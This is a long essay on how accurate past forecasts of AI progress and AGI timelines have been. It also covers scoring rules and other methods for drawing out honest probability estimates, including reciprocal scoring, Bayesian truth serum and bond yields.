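Simon was more optimistic than most of his colleagues. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked others in the field how long computers would take to reach adult human intelligence, and most answered 50 years or more. The poll covered 67 researchers in AI and computer science, according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions*. Computers had not reached that level by 2022, so only those who chose more than 50 years were right.

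AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* reports that people who predict AI in public tend to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. This makes sense because someone who expects AI soon has more reason to write about it. The same page reports that predictions from before 1980 were probably too early as a group, but the dataset has only six of them. The common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic therefore rests on a few public statements, and Michie's much larger poll contradicts it.

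*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of old AI predictions. It uses a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the year to which the predictor gave an even chance, the midpoint of a range, or the median answer from a group of experts. This made the predictions comparable but discarded any stated uncertainty, so "between 2020 and 2080" became the same prediction as "2050". Armstrong and Sotala also seem to have counted Michie's poll of 67 researchers as one prediction, with the same weight as one person's.

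Experts' predicted dates for AGI often differed by fifty years. At least one date in each such pair must be wrong by 25 years or more, so many of these experts must have been poor forecasters no matter when AGI arrives.

Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular explanations for the dates. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 were within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The other is that forecasters always predict AI in 15 to 25 years, soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to check the prediction during their careers. The data fit this explanation better, since about a third of the predictions were for 16 to 25 years ahead.

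It can be reasonable to keep predicting for decades that AI is twenty years away. If AI had a 3.4 percent chance of arriving each year, there would always be an even chance of its arriving within the next twenty years, and a one in eight chance that sixty years would pass without it. A long run of such predictions is therefore evidence against the forecasters, though weaker than the jokes about them suggest.

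The study's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced this to a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster justified the prediction, and "expert authority" meant roughly that the forecaster relied on expert judgement without giving further reasons. The inventor Ray Kurzweil was counted as both an expert and a non-expert because he only sometimes gave reasons. Armstrong then counted the predictions again by group.

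| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

In the sparse data available, AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect AI in 10 to 25 years. AGI researchers may know more about the subject, or people who think AGI is near may be more likely to choose to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is correct or which group was right.

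Armstrong and Sotala also found that current predictions resembled 15 that had already failed. This is weak evidence that the current ones will fail too, because the failed group could include only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012, which excluded even bad predictions of AI in 2050.

Sceptics have also made predictions about AI that proved partly wrong. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched the field, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. The Dartmouth organisers hoped that a small group could make significant progress in one summer. Dreyfus argued in the 1960s that progress on programs that manipulate explicit symbols would stall. He was largely right about those programs, but machine-learning systems later did many of the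 things he had thought computers could not do.

One early set of forecasts has held up well so far. In 2011 and 2012 Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts. He asked them when AI would be roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming "(or better, perhaps unevenly)", assuming that no catastrophe halted progress. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014) reports that 20 of them gave complete answers about dates. Their median answers were 2025 for a 10 percent chance of such AI, 2035 for 50 percent and 2070 for 90 percent.

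By late 2026 AI systems outperformed most specialists in parts of mathematics and could finish programming tasks that take a person a day or more. Science and engineering are harder to judge. If the milestone arrives between now and 2035, it will fall between the experts' 10 percent and 50 percent dates, which is an ordinary result for a good forecast. But one milestone isn't enough to show that a group is well calibrated. AI Impacts' guide lists ten surveys, so one of them could easily look accurate by luck. Another on the list, of 26 technologists, put human-level AI in 2085.

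### The scored record since 2021

More recent forecasters have given dates and probabilities in answer to precise questions, so others can grade their forecasts. Most of the questions are about benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems.

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt started a contest to predict benchmark scores. Sarma and colleagues report that scores on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, rose so fast that they reached levels forecasters had thought very unlikely. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

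The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* graded the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by 2025. Four of those 38 concerned AI milestones. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
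|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same language models produced all four of these outcomes, so this was closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The superforecasters' probabilities imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four if the outcomes were independent, but that chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, or 8.6 percent using the experts' probabilities, if the outcomes always occurred together. The result should therefore reduce trust in the superforecasters' views on AI by much less than the 1 in 32,000 figure suggests.

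The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the two groups had expected 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes respectively. The tournament's forecasters did not underestimate technology in general, so their error about AI needs a more specific explanation.

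Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters were no more accurate than uninformed guesses. Two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the typical individual. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such rules. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose quickly.

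A different group did much better in 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected forecasts for the year from 421 people, mostly readers who expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI later compared the group's median forecasts with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The group was also nearly right about a test of machine-learning research, but its forecasts were too high for a programming test and too low for a hacking test.

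Their forecasts of AI's effects outside benchmarks were less accurate. They expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. They also expected 2 percent of Americans to call computers or technology the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6 percent did.

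The optimists' success on benchmarks doesn't confirm their views about AGI. Within the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. Someone can agree that scores will rise quickly and still think the tests leave out most of what a job requires. Epoch AI gives the example of Erdil, who argued publicly for timelines of several decades and disagreed with forecasters who had shorter timelines mainly about how much benchmarks mean.

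### Where forecasts for 2026 went wrong

Todd, whose October 2026 comparison found superforecasters the furthest behind, was also a forecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The score had reached 94 percent by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast, though he had been more optimistic than most of the panel.

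| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by end of 2026 (Todd) | 23% | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success, by end of 2026 (most panelists) | 3 hours | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, by end of 2025 (most panelists) | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

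Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. A rise from 2 to 4 percent was about as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he says his later forecasts were more accurate.

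The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked AI researchers when AI would solve an unsolved problem like those on the Millennium Prize list, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million reward. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers up to that time. According to Todd, the median answer was about 2054. OpenAI solved one of the listed problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. In November, Williams reported, a mathematician and Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is also on the list.

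Other forecasters came closer but still underestimated the pace of progress. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Todd gave a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. Events given a 7 percent chance should happen about one time in fourteen, so Todd may have been unlucky, but he calls his forecast "woefully off". In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted fast progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus dismissed the prediction as "pure fantasy".

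Even so, a 28-year error about mathematics doesn't imply a 28-year error about AGI. The previous year's survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could do every task, so many researchers seem to have thought that solving a Millennium problem would take more than an ordinary worker's ability. AI solved one of these problems and helped to solve another while still doing badly at much ordinary work. The researchers were wrong about which tasks are hard for machines, and the opposite error is also possible, where a skill that everyone expects to come easily delays AGI for decades.

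Some forecasts were about right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's speed. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have predicted events well. His own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

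### A correction, or wider ranges

Early public predictions overestimated the pace of AI progress, while recent benchmark forecasts underestimated it. A forecaster in 1985 might have concluded that AI always takes longer than people expect, and doubled every estimate of how long it would take. Following that rule in 2022 would have made the forecasting errors of the next four years much worse. This is a reason to doubt any permanent correction, including the now tempting assumption that AI will always arrive sooner than expected.

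The two sets of errors are also about different things. Simon predicted machines that could do all human work, while most of the forecasts since 2021 were about test scores a few months or years ahead. The only recent forecasts of AGI itself that have proved wrong are those whose dates have already passed. Benchmark scores could keep improving faster than forecasters expect while AGI takes longer than they expect.

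There is good reason to adjust short-range forecasts towards faster progress when they concern skills that a program can check. Different groups underestimated progress for several years, and Todd can explain why he did. But the adjustment should be modest, because the AI Digest's respondents made almost no error on FrontierMath in 2025, and forecasters who have already adjusted for past underestimates should not do so again.

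Changes in survey answers do not by themselves justify a larger correction to AGI dates. Grace and colleagues report that the even-chance date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, from 2164 to 2116. If researchers could foresee another change like that, they should make it now, because a good forecast already includes everything the forecaster expects to learn. But the size and timing of these shifts have been hard to foresee. The date for high-level machine intelligence barely moved for six years and then jumped.

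The record does support a wider range of dates for AGI, as Armstrong and Sotala recommended in 2012. But widening a range does more than express caution, because it can also change the probability that AGI will arrive by a given date. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive eventually, gives it an even chance of arriving within 24 years of the end of 2026, and is 80 percent sure that it will take between 8 and 72 years. The table shows what happens if they shift or widen this forecast, assuming that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve.

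| Change to the forecast | Even chance within | 80 percent range | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 years | 8–72 years | 2% | 95% |
| Halve all waits | 12 years | 4–36 years | 10% | 99% |
| Double all waits | 48 years | 16–144 years | 0.2% | 80% |
| Widen the range | 24 years | 2.7–216 years | 15% | 80% |

Widening the forecast range lowers the probability of AGI within a century as much as doubling every wait does, and it raises the probability of AGI by 2030 more than halving every wait does. A forecaster who takes past errors seriously should therefore be less sure that AGI will arrive within a century and less sure that it won't arrive in the next few years. People who cite failed forecasts usually draw only one of these conclusions.

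### From months to a century

Accurate forecasts of next year's test scores don't prove that anyone can forecast decades ahead. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides the best direct evidence on longer forecasts. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked experts and well-educated generalists which countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which countries' borders would change. The last of these 25-year forecasts reached its end date in 2022.

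Forecasts by experts on nuclear proliferation show that some people can predict with skill 25 years ahead. At both 10 and 25 years, the experts were much more accurate than a rule that predicted no change. They also beat a rule that gave every country the average rate of change, even though Tetlock and colleagues gave that rule an unfair advantage by calculating the rate from what had actually happened. When the experts gave an event a chance above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-experts.

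In forecasts about borders, specialists did no better than generalists, though both beat the average rate. Errors also grew two and a half times as fast over time as they did for nuclear weapons. It would have been hard to predict in which subject expertise would help, and nobody knows which of the two AGI resembles more.

The study was also small, with only 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Fifteen of them counted as proliferation experts. Participants spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from a scale with steps of ten percentage points, so 65 percent of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they gave forecasters a reasonable chance of success by choosing things that change slowly, in a fairly calm period.

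AGI is harder to forecast than nuclear proliferation partly because no one has built it yet. By 1988 several countries had nuclear weapons, and experts knew roughly what a country needed to build them and which governments were trying, so they were forecasting who would copy an existing technology. Forecasting AGI is more like trying in 1920 to forecast the first atomic bomb.

Tetlock also asked in 1997 for forecasts of nuclear war over periods of up to a century. Proliferation experts put the chance within 25 years at 11 percent, and non-experts put it at 18 percent. No such war had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better. For the full century, the experts gave 40 percent and the non-experts 42 percent. Even if the experts' better 25-year score is a good reason to trust them, it hardly changes the estimate for 2097, because the two groups' forecasts for the full century are nearly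 the same.

The 2022 tournament gives another reason for caution about using short-range accuracy to choose between long-range views. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of various catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate participants were not consistently more or less worried than the others. These were estimates of risk, however, not of AGI's arrival.

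Longer forecasts also make arithmetic errors more likely. A 1 percent chance each year adds up to 63 percent over a century, if the chance stays the same and the years are independent. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave a country at least a 10 percent chance for the first five years usually raised it too little for later periods. For AGI, a steady 10 percent chance every five years adds up to 88 percent by 2126. Someone who gives 10 percent for the next five years and 50 percent for the century has probably made the same mistake, unless they expect progress to slow down or think AGI may be impossible to build.

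For Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for a larger record of forecasts over ten years or more and found little he could learn from. Many forecasts were too vague to grade. One from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple rule to compare the forecasts with. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether an expert who was right half the time showed skill on hard questions or did no better than a coin toss.

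Some of the precise forecasts he lists came fairly close. A 1972 forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 was slightly above the actual figure of about 370. A 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000 was too high by about 4 percent. Both quantities change slowly and have long records, so these successes are a better guide to forecasts of computing power than to forecasts of a discovery.

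Muehlhauser does not conclude that long-range forecasting is impossible. Most questions in the tournaments that identified the superforecasters closed within six months, but some stayed open longer. About a year before those questions closed, superforecasters were still well above chance and roughly as accurate as they were four months before closing. Ordinary forecasters did no better than chance a year out. These results are compatible with the best forecasters losing accuracy slowly, but extrapolating from one year to a hundred would be a guess.

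Nobody has graded a forecast of AGI over a full century. Even one made at the Dartmouth conference in 1956 would not come due until 2056. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do all human work by 1985, and he was wrong. If he had said within a hundred years, he would have until 2065 to be proved right.

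## Whether forecasters can be led to say what they believe

Forecasters lose nothing by misstating their beliefs if nobody will ever grade their predictions. For short-range questions, tournament organisers address this with scoring rules, formulas that grade a probability once the outcome is known. A well-chosen rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe, but it can't make the belief a good one. Someone who is 90 percent sure of AGI by 2030 for no reason will still expect to do best by reporting 90 percent.

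### Why the Brier score rewards sincerity

The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known scoring rule in 1950 to grade weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A report of 80 percent receives a penalty of 0.2², or 0.04, if the event happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports 80 percent and believes it expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.16.

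No other report does as well. If the forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term on the right depends only on the belief, so the forecaster can't change it. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*.

Under the logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln *q* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *q*) if it doesn't. As *q* rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). This rate is negative when *q* is below *p* and positive when *q* is above it, so the expected penalty is again lowest at *q* = *p*. Singh, Chau and Muandet (*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, 2025) call a rule strictly proper if the true belief is the only report with the best expected score. Both rules meet this definition.

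The table gives the expected penalties for someone who believes the probability is 80 percent. The last column is for a rule that uses the unsquared distance.

| Report | Brier | Logarithmic | Plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

Scoring by the plain distance between forecast and outcome rewards exaggeration, although it looks as fair as the other two rules. Someone who believes 80 percent gets the best score on average by reporting 100. Under the logarithmic score, the same person does worse on average by reporting 99 than by reporting 50, and a single false claim of certainty brings an infinite penalty that later forecasts can't offset.

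Even a strictly proper scoring rule can fail to encourage honest forecasts if only the winner gets a prize. If ten people all believe an event is 80 percent likely and nine of them report that, the tenth can report 99 percent and have an 80 percent chance of winning outright. An honest report would only tie with the others.

### Penalties that arrive too late

An organiser could charge forecasters $1,000 multiplied by their Brier penalty. A forecaster who believes 80 percent but reports 50 would then pay $90 more on average. But if the bill comes in 2126, the forecaster's descendants would have to pay it, and if money earns 3 percent a year after inflation, that $90 is worth less than $5 today.

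Delay can also push reports up or down. A question about AGI by 2126 can resolve "yes" in any year, but "no" only at the end. A forecaster who expects to die in 2070, and cares only about penalties they will live to pay, can ignore every outcome except AGI by 2070. The Brier penalty for reporting *q* is then (1 − *q*)², so the best report is 100 percent, whatever they believe. Someone who thinks money will be worthless once AGI exists has the opposite incentive. They care only about the penalty they would pay if AGI has not arrived by 2126, which is *q*², so their best report is 0.

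### Exaggeration that is hard to detect

Small probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes are known quickly. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95 percent chance of scoring better than G.

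1. F and G differ only on events with a true probability below 1 percent, which is one question in a hundred.
2. On those questions, F's expected advantage under the logarithmic score is tiny, in the region of 0.01. Averaged over all the questions, it shrinks to around 0.01², or 0.0001.
3. Luck makes average scores vary by an amount that falls only with the square root of the number of forecasts.
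4. For luck to shrink below the advantage, the number of forecasts has to be on the order of 1/0.01⁴, or a hundred million.

With the Brier score, F's advantage is even smaller, and the number rises to about a trillion. By contrast, Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that about 100 questions are enough to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones.

A hundred million forecasts are needed largely because F and G answer different questions, and one of them may get an easier set. If both answered the same questions, this luck would mostly cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under the logarithmic score. If an organiser could ask only about events with a true probability below 1 percent, about a thousand would be enough. That is still more rare events than most tournaments include, and the organiser would have to know in advance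 which events were that rare.

A floor of 1 percent matters for sceptics, but not for forecasters who give AGI within the century a 40 or 80 percent chance. A track record of ordinary length could not show whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a 0.4 percent chance by 2043 was better than a cautious 1 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the logarithmic score encourages inflated estimates. The penalty for calling an event impossible is unlimited if the event happens, so they think a forecaster who has only a range in mind will rationally report the high end. This overstates the incentive. If a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent, reporting the average, about 5 percent, gives the lowest expected penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in a footnote, though they think the median may be closer to what people mean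 by a "true belief". But 5 percent is the probability this forecaster should give the event, so the score still rewards sincerity.

### Why ranges cannot earn a strict reward

A forecaster who sincerely believes "somewhere between 10 and 80 percent" has a different problem. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved in 2012 that no scoring rule that gives a single number as the score can be strictly proper for ranges. Singh and colleagues prove a similar result, and a simple case shows why it holds:

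1. A person who believes exactly 80 percent should not expect a better score from reporting "0 to 100 percent". Otherwise the rule would reward them for feigning ignorance.
2. A person who is completely ignorant should not expect a better score from reporting "80 percent", whichever probability in their range is the right one. Otherwise the rule could reward them for feigning knowledge.
3. If the right probability is 80 percent, neither report can beat the other, so the two must have the same expected score.

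The same reasoning applies to every other percentage, so a rule that never rewards dishonesty can't reward a person for reporting what they know instead of answering "0 to 100 percent".

Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) defines a set of ranges as calibrated if the number of events that happen lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Ten forecasts of "10 to 80 percent" pass if between one and eight of the events happen, and ten forecasts of "0 to 100 percent" pass however many happen.

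Singh and colleagues found a way around the impossibility by using chance. Before the forecaster reports a range, the decision-maker announces that they will pick a random point in it and act on that number. The forecaster then receives a share of the benefit from the decision. A forecaster whose real range is 10 to 80 percent might be tempted to report only the midpoint, 45 percent. But if the draw falls three tenths of the way along the range, the forecaster's real range implies acting on 31 percent, while the report makes the decision-maker act on 45. The real range is the only report that gives the right number for every draw.

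This works only if forecasters judge their own prospects with the same random weights, and someone who rejects precise probabilities may refuse to do so. The payment also depends on the outcome, so a forecaster of AGI would still have to wait until the outcome is known to be paid.

### Predicting other forecasters

If the outcome comes too late, an organiser can grade forecasts against other forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe how:

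1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into teams that don't communicate.
2. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other team.
3. Pay each one according to how close they came.

Nobody has to wait a century for the result. The hope is that forecasters who expect the other team to look for the truth will look for it too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls the truth a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

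Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can agree on an answer other than the truth. Karger and colleagues give the example of Anna, Bob and Charlie, who have to forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if their answers match. They could all answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Each answer is stable, because anyone who changes theirs alone loses the prize. Only 500 million remains stable if Anna always works hard, the others know that somebody does, the prize is worth the effort, and everyone expects hard work to lead to the same answer.

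For AGI, the weakest assumption is that hard work leads to one answer, because Erdil and Kokotajlo have both worked hard on the subject and still disagree. In a mathematical version of the argument, Karger and colleagues find that a forecaster who cares about both the truth and the prize reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the estimate they expect from the others. In their model these two estimates are the same. But a sceptic who believes 30 percent, expects the other team to say 80 percent and weights the two equally would report 55 percent.

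Karger and colleagues discuss this danger and three others. They propose countering expected bias by recruiting people known to be well calibrated, but nobody has that reputation for forecasts of AGI a century ahead. A forecaster may also ignore private evidence that the other team lacks. Large teams reduce this risk. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the evidence, the chance that all miss it is 0.5 percent. The remaining dangers are laziness and collusion, which organisers can limit by keeping teams anonymous and having judges grade the written reasons.

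Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast things such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather at the end of the month. One group competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, a second for prizes based on closeness to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third for prizes drawn at random. On a scale where lower is better, the groups' median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. On another measure, which used each person's full spread of forecasts, the second group did slightly worse than the first but better than the third.

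That is good evidence that the method makes people try harder when there is something to find out, but much weaker evidence about AGI, where more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor add that later forecasters can easily converge on published medians. A new team asked about AGI before 2100 could score well by repeating the expert panel's 80 percent. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a 2022 paper that Tetlock co-wrote, recommends such measures as a supplement to scores based on real outcomes.

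### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring pays people to report what others will say. In 2004 Dražen Prelec, a psychologist and economist at MIT, proposed a method that pays them for their own opinion. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer earns

ln(actual share who gave it / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. There is a further reward for predicting the others' answers accurately. The winning answers are therefore those that are more common than people predicted.

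The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Suppose a survey asks whether AGI is more likely than not by 2050. Everyone agrees beforehand that the share of respondents who privately think so is either 60 percent or 20 percent, with equal chances. A respondent who thinks so should raise the probability of the 60 percent case to 75 percent, and so expects half the respondents to say yes. A respondent who doesn't think so expects only a third to say yes.

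If the true share is 60 percent, the average prediction is 42.5 percent, and "yes" earns ln(0.60/0.425), or 0.34. If the true share is 20 percent, "yes" loses 0.59. Working out the chances for each kind of respondent gives these expected scores, assuming that the others are honest:

| Private opinion | Answers "yes" | Answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | +0.05 |

Both kinds of respondent do best by telling the truth, and scoring them doesn't require knowing when AGI arrives. According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study found that Prelec's method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe a variant called choice-matching, in which a person's score depends partly on how well others who chose the same answer predicted the whole group's answers.

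The proof assumes a large group of respondents who start with the same view of how opinions might be distributed and differ only because they have different evidence. AI researchers probably don't meet that condition, since many respondents to the 2023 survey thought their views on timing were typical even though the answers varied widely. Truth serum also measures only sincerity, so a group that shares a mistake can report it honestly and score well.

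### What interest rates might reveal

Investors reveal some of their beliefs by what they buy, and they lose money if they are wrong. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) are therefore a promising guide to when AI will transform the world. People who expect to be far richer or dead in twenty years have less reason to save now, so they lend less and borrowers have to offer higher rates.

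In the simplest textbook model, the real interest rate is *ρ* + *γg*, where *ρ* measures impatience, *g* is expected growth, and *γ* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 1 percent and *γ* at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. A 1 percent annual risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to the rate.

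Chow and colleagues compared real interest rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with later growth, and found that higher rates tended to precede faster growth over 10 to 20 years. There are few independent cases because the periods overlap and the oldest data start in 1985, but survey data from 89 countries showed a similar pattern. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that time or markets were badly wrong.

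Interest rates are still far below what explosive growth would imply. The neutral real rate is the rate that neither stimulates nor slows an economy. Across eleven advanced economies it averages roughly 1.2 percent, up from about −0.3 percent after the financial crisis, according to Federal Reserve Board estimates reported by Haver Analytics. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not yet appeared in interest rates.

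These figures can't rule out a moderate probability. If investors thought there was a 20 percent chance that money would become worthless within 30 years, through extinction or unlimited plenty, a 30-year bond should lose about a fifth of its price. That would add only about 0.7 percentage points to its yield, the annual return to a buyer who holds it to maturity. Government borrowing or an ageing population could easily hide a change that small.

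Critics have also questioned whether the theory gets people's behaviour right. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. Someone who expects AI to bring medical treatments that no money can buy today, for example, has a reason to save more. People who fear extinction may also keep saving, because their savings matter only if they survive. Rates could also rise because households compete for wealth before AI arrives, which in the model of *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) could push rates up well before any breakthrough.

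*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), the most direct test so far, found the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. It examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading companies released new AI models. On average, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases that coincided with the median forecast date for AGI on Metaculus moving earlier.

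The falls around those 17 releases are unlikely to be luck, though the strength of the evidence depends on the test. If releases had no effect and their dates were random within each year, results this extreme over the six weeks before and after a release would occur about 4 percent of the time. The figure is 12 percent in a test that allows for companies reacting to one another's releases. Leaving out any one release made little difference, but the result was no longer statistically significant without certain pairs or trios.

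Nobody knows what the falls in yields mean. In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, showed that this kind of model can't separate "doom" from "bliss", because a dollar is useless in both. The Two Cents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, doubts that investors were expecting less growth at all. Good news about AI might instead lower yields by improving public finances, which would make government debt safer, or by enriching wealthy people who save much of what they gain. Andrews and Farboodi report that follow-up work, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields rose around the release of models that anyone can download.

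Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors take AI seriously, but we can infer little from them about the probability of AGI. A machine could meet the definition of AGI but spread as slowly as electricity did, and so hardly affect interest rates. And a 30-year bond bought today matures in 2056, so its price reflects little of what investors expect in the following seventy years.

### Motives to misstate

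Company leaders have the most obvious motive to exaggerate, since investors will pay more for a share in a company that seems close to AGI. They sometimes also have a motive to play down how close AGI is, for example when a government is considering stricter rules. These motives aren't evidence that anyone misstated a belief. In Todd's comparison, the leaders' recent predictions were only slightly too optimistic, which counts against gross exaggeration about the near term but can't show what they privately expected.

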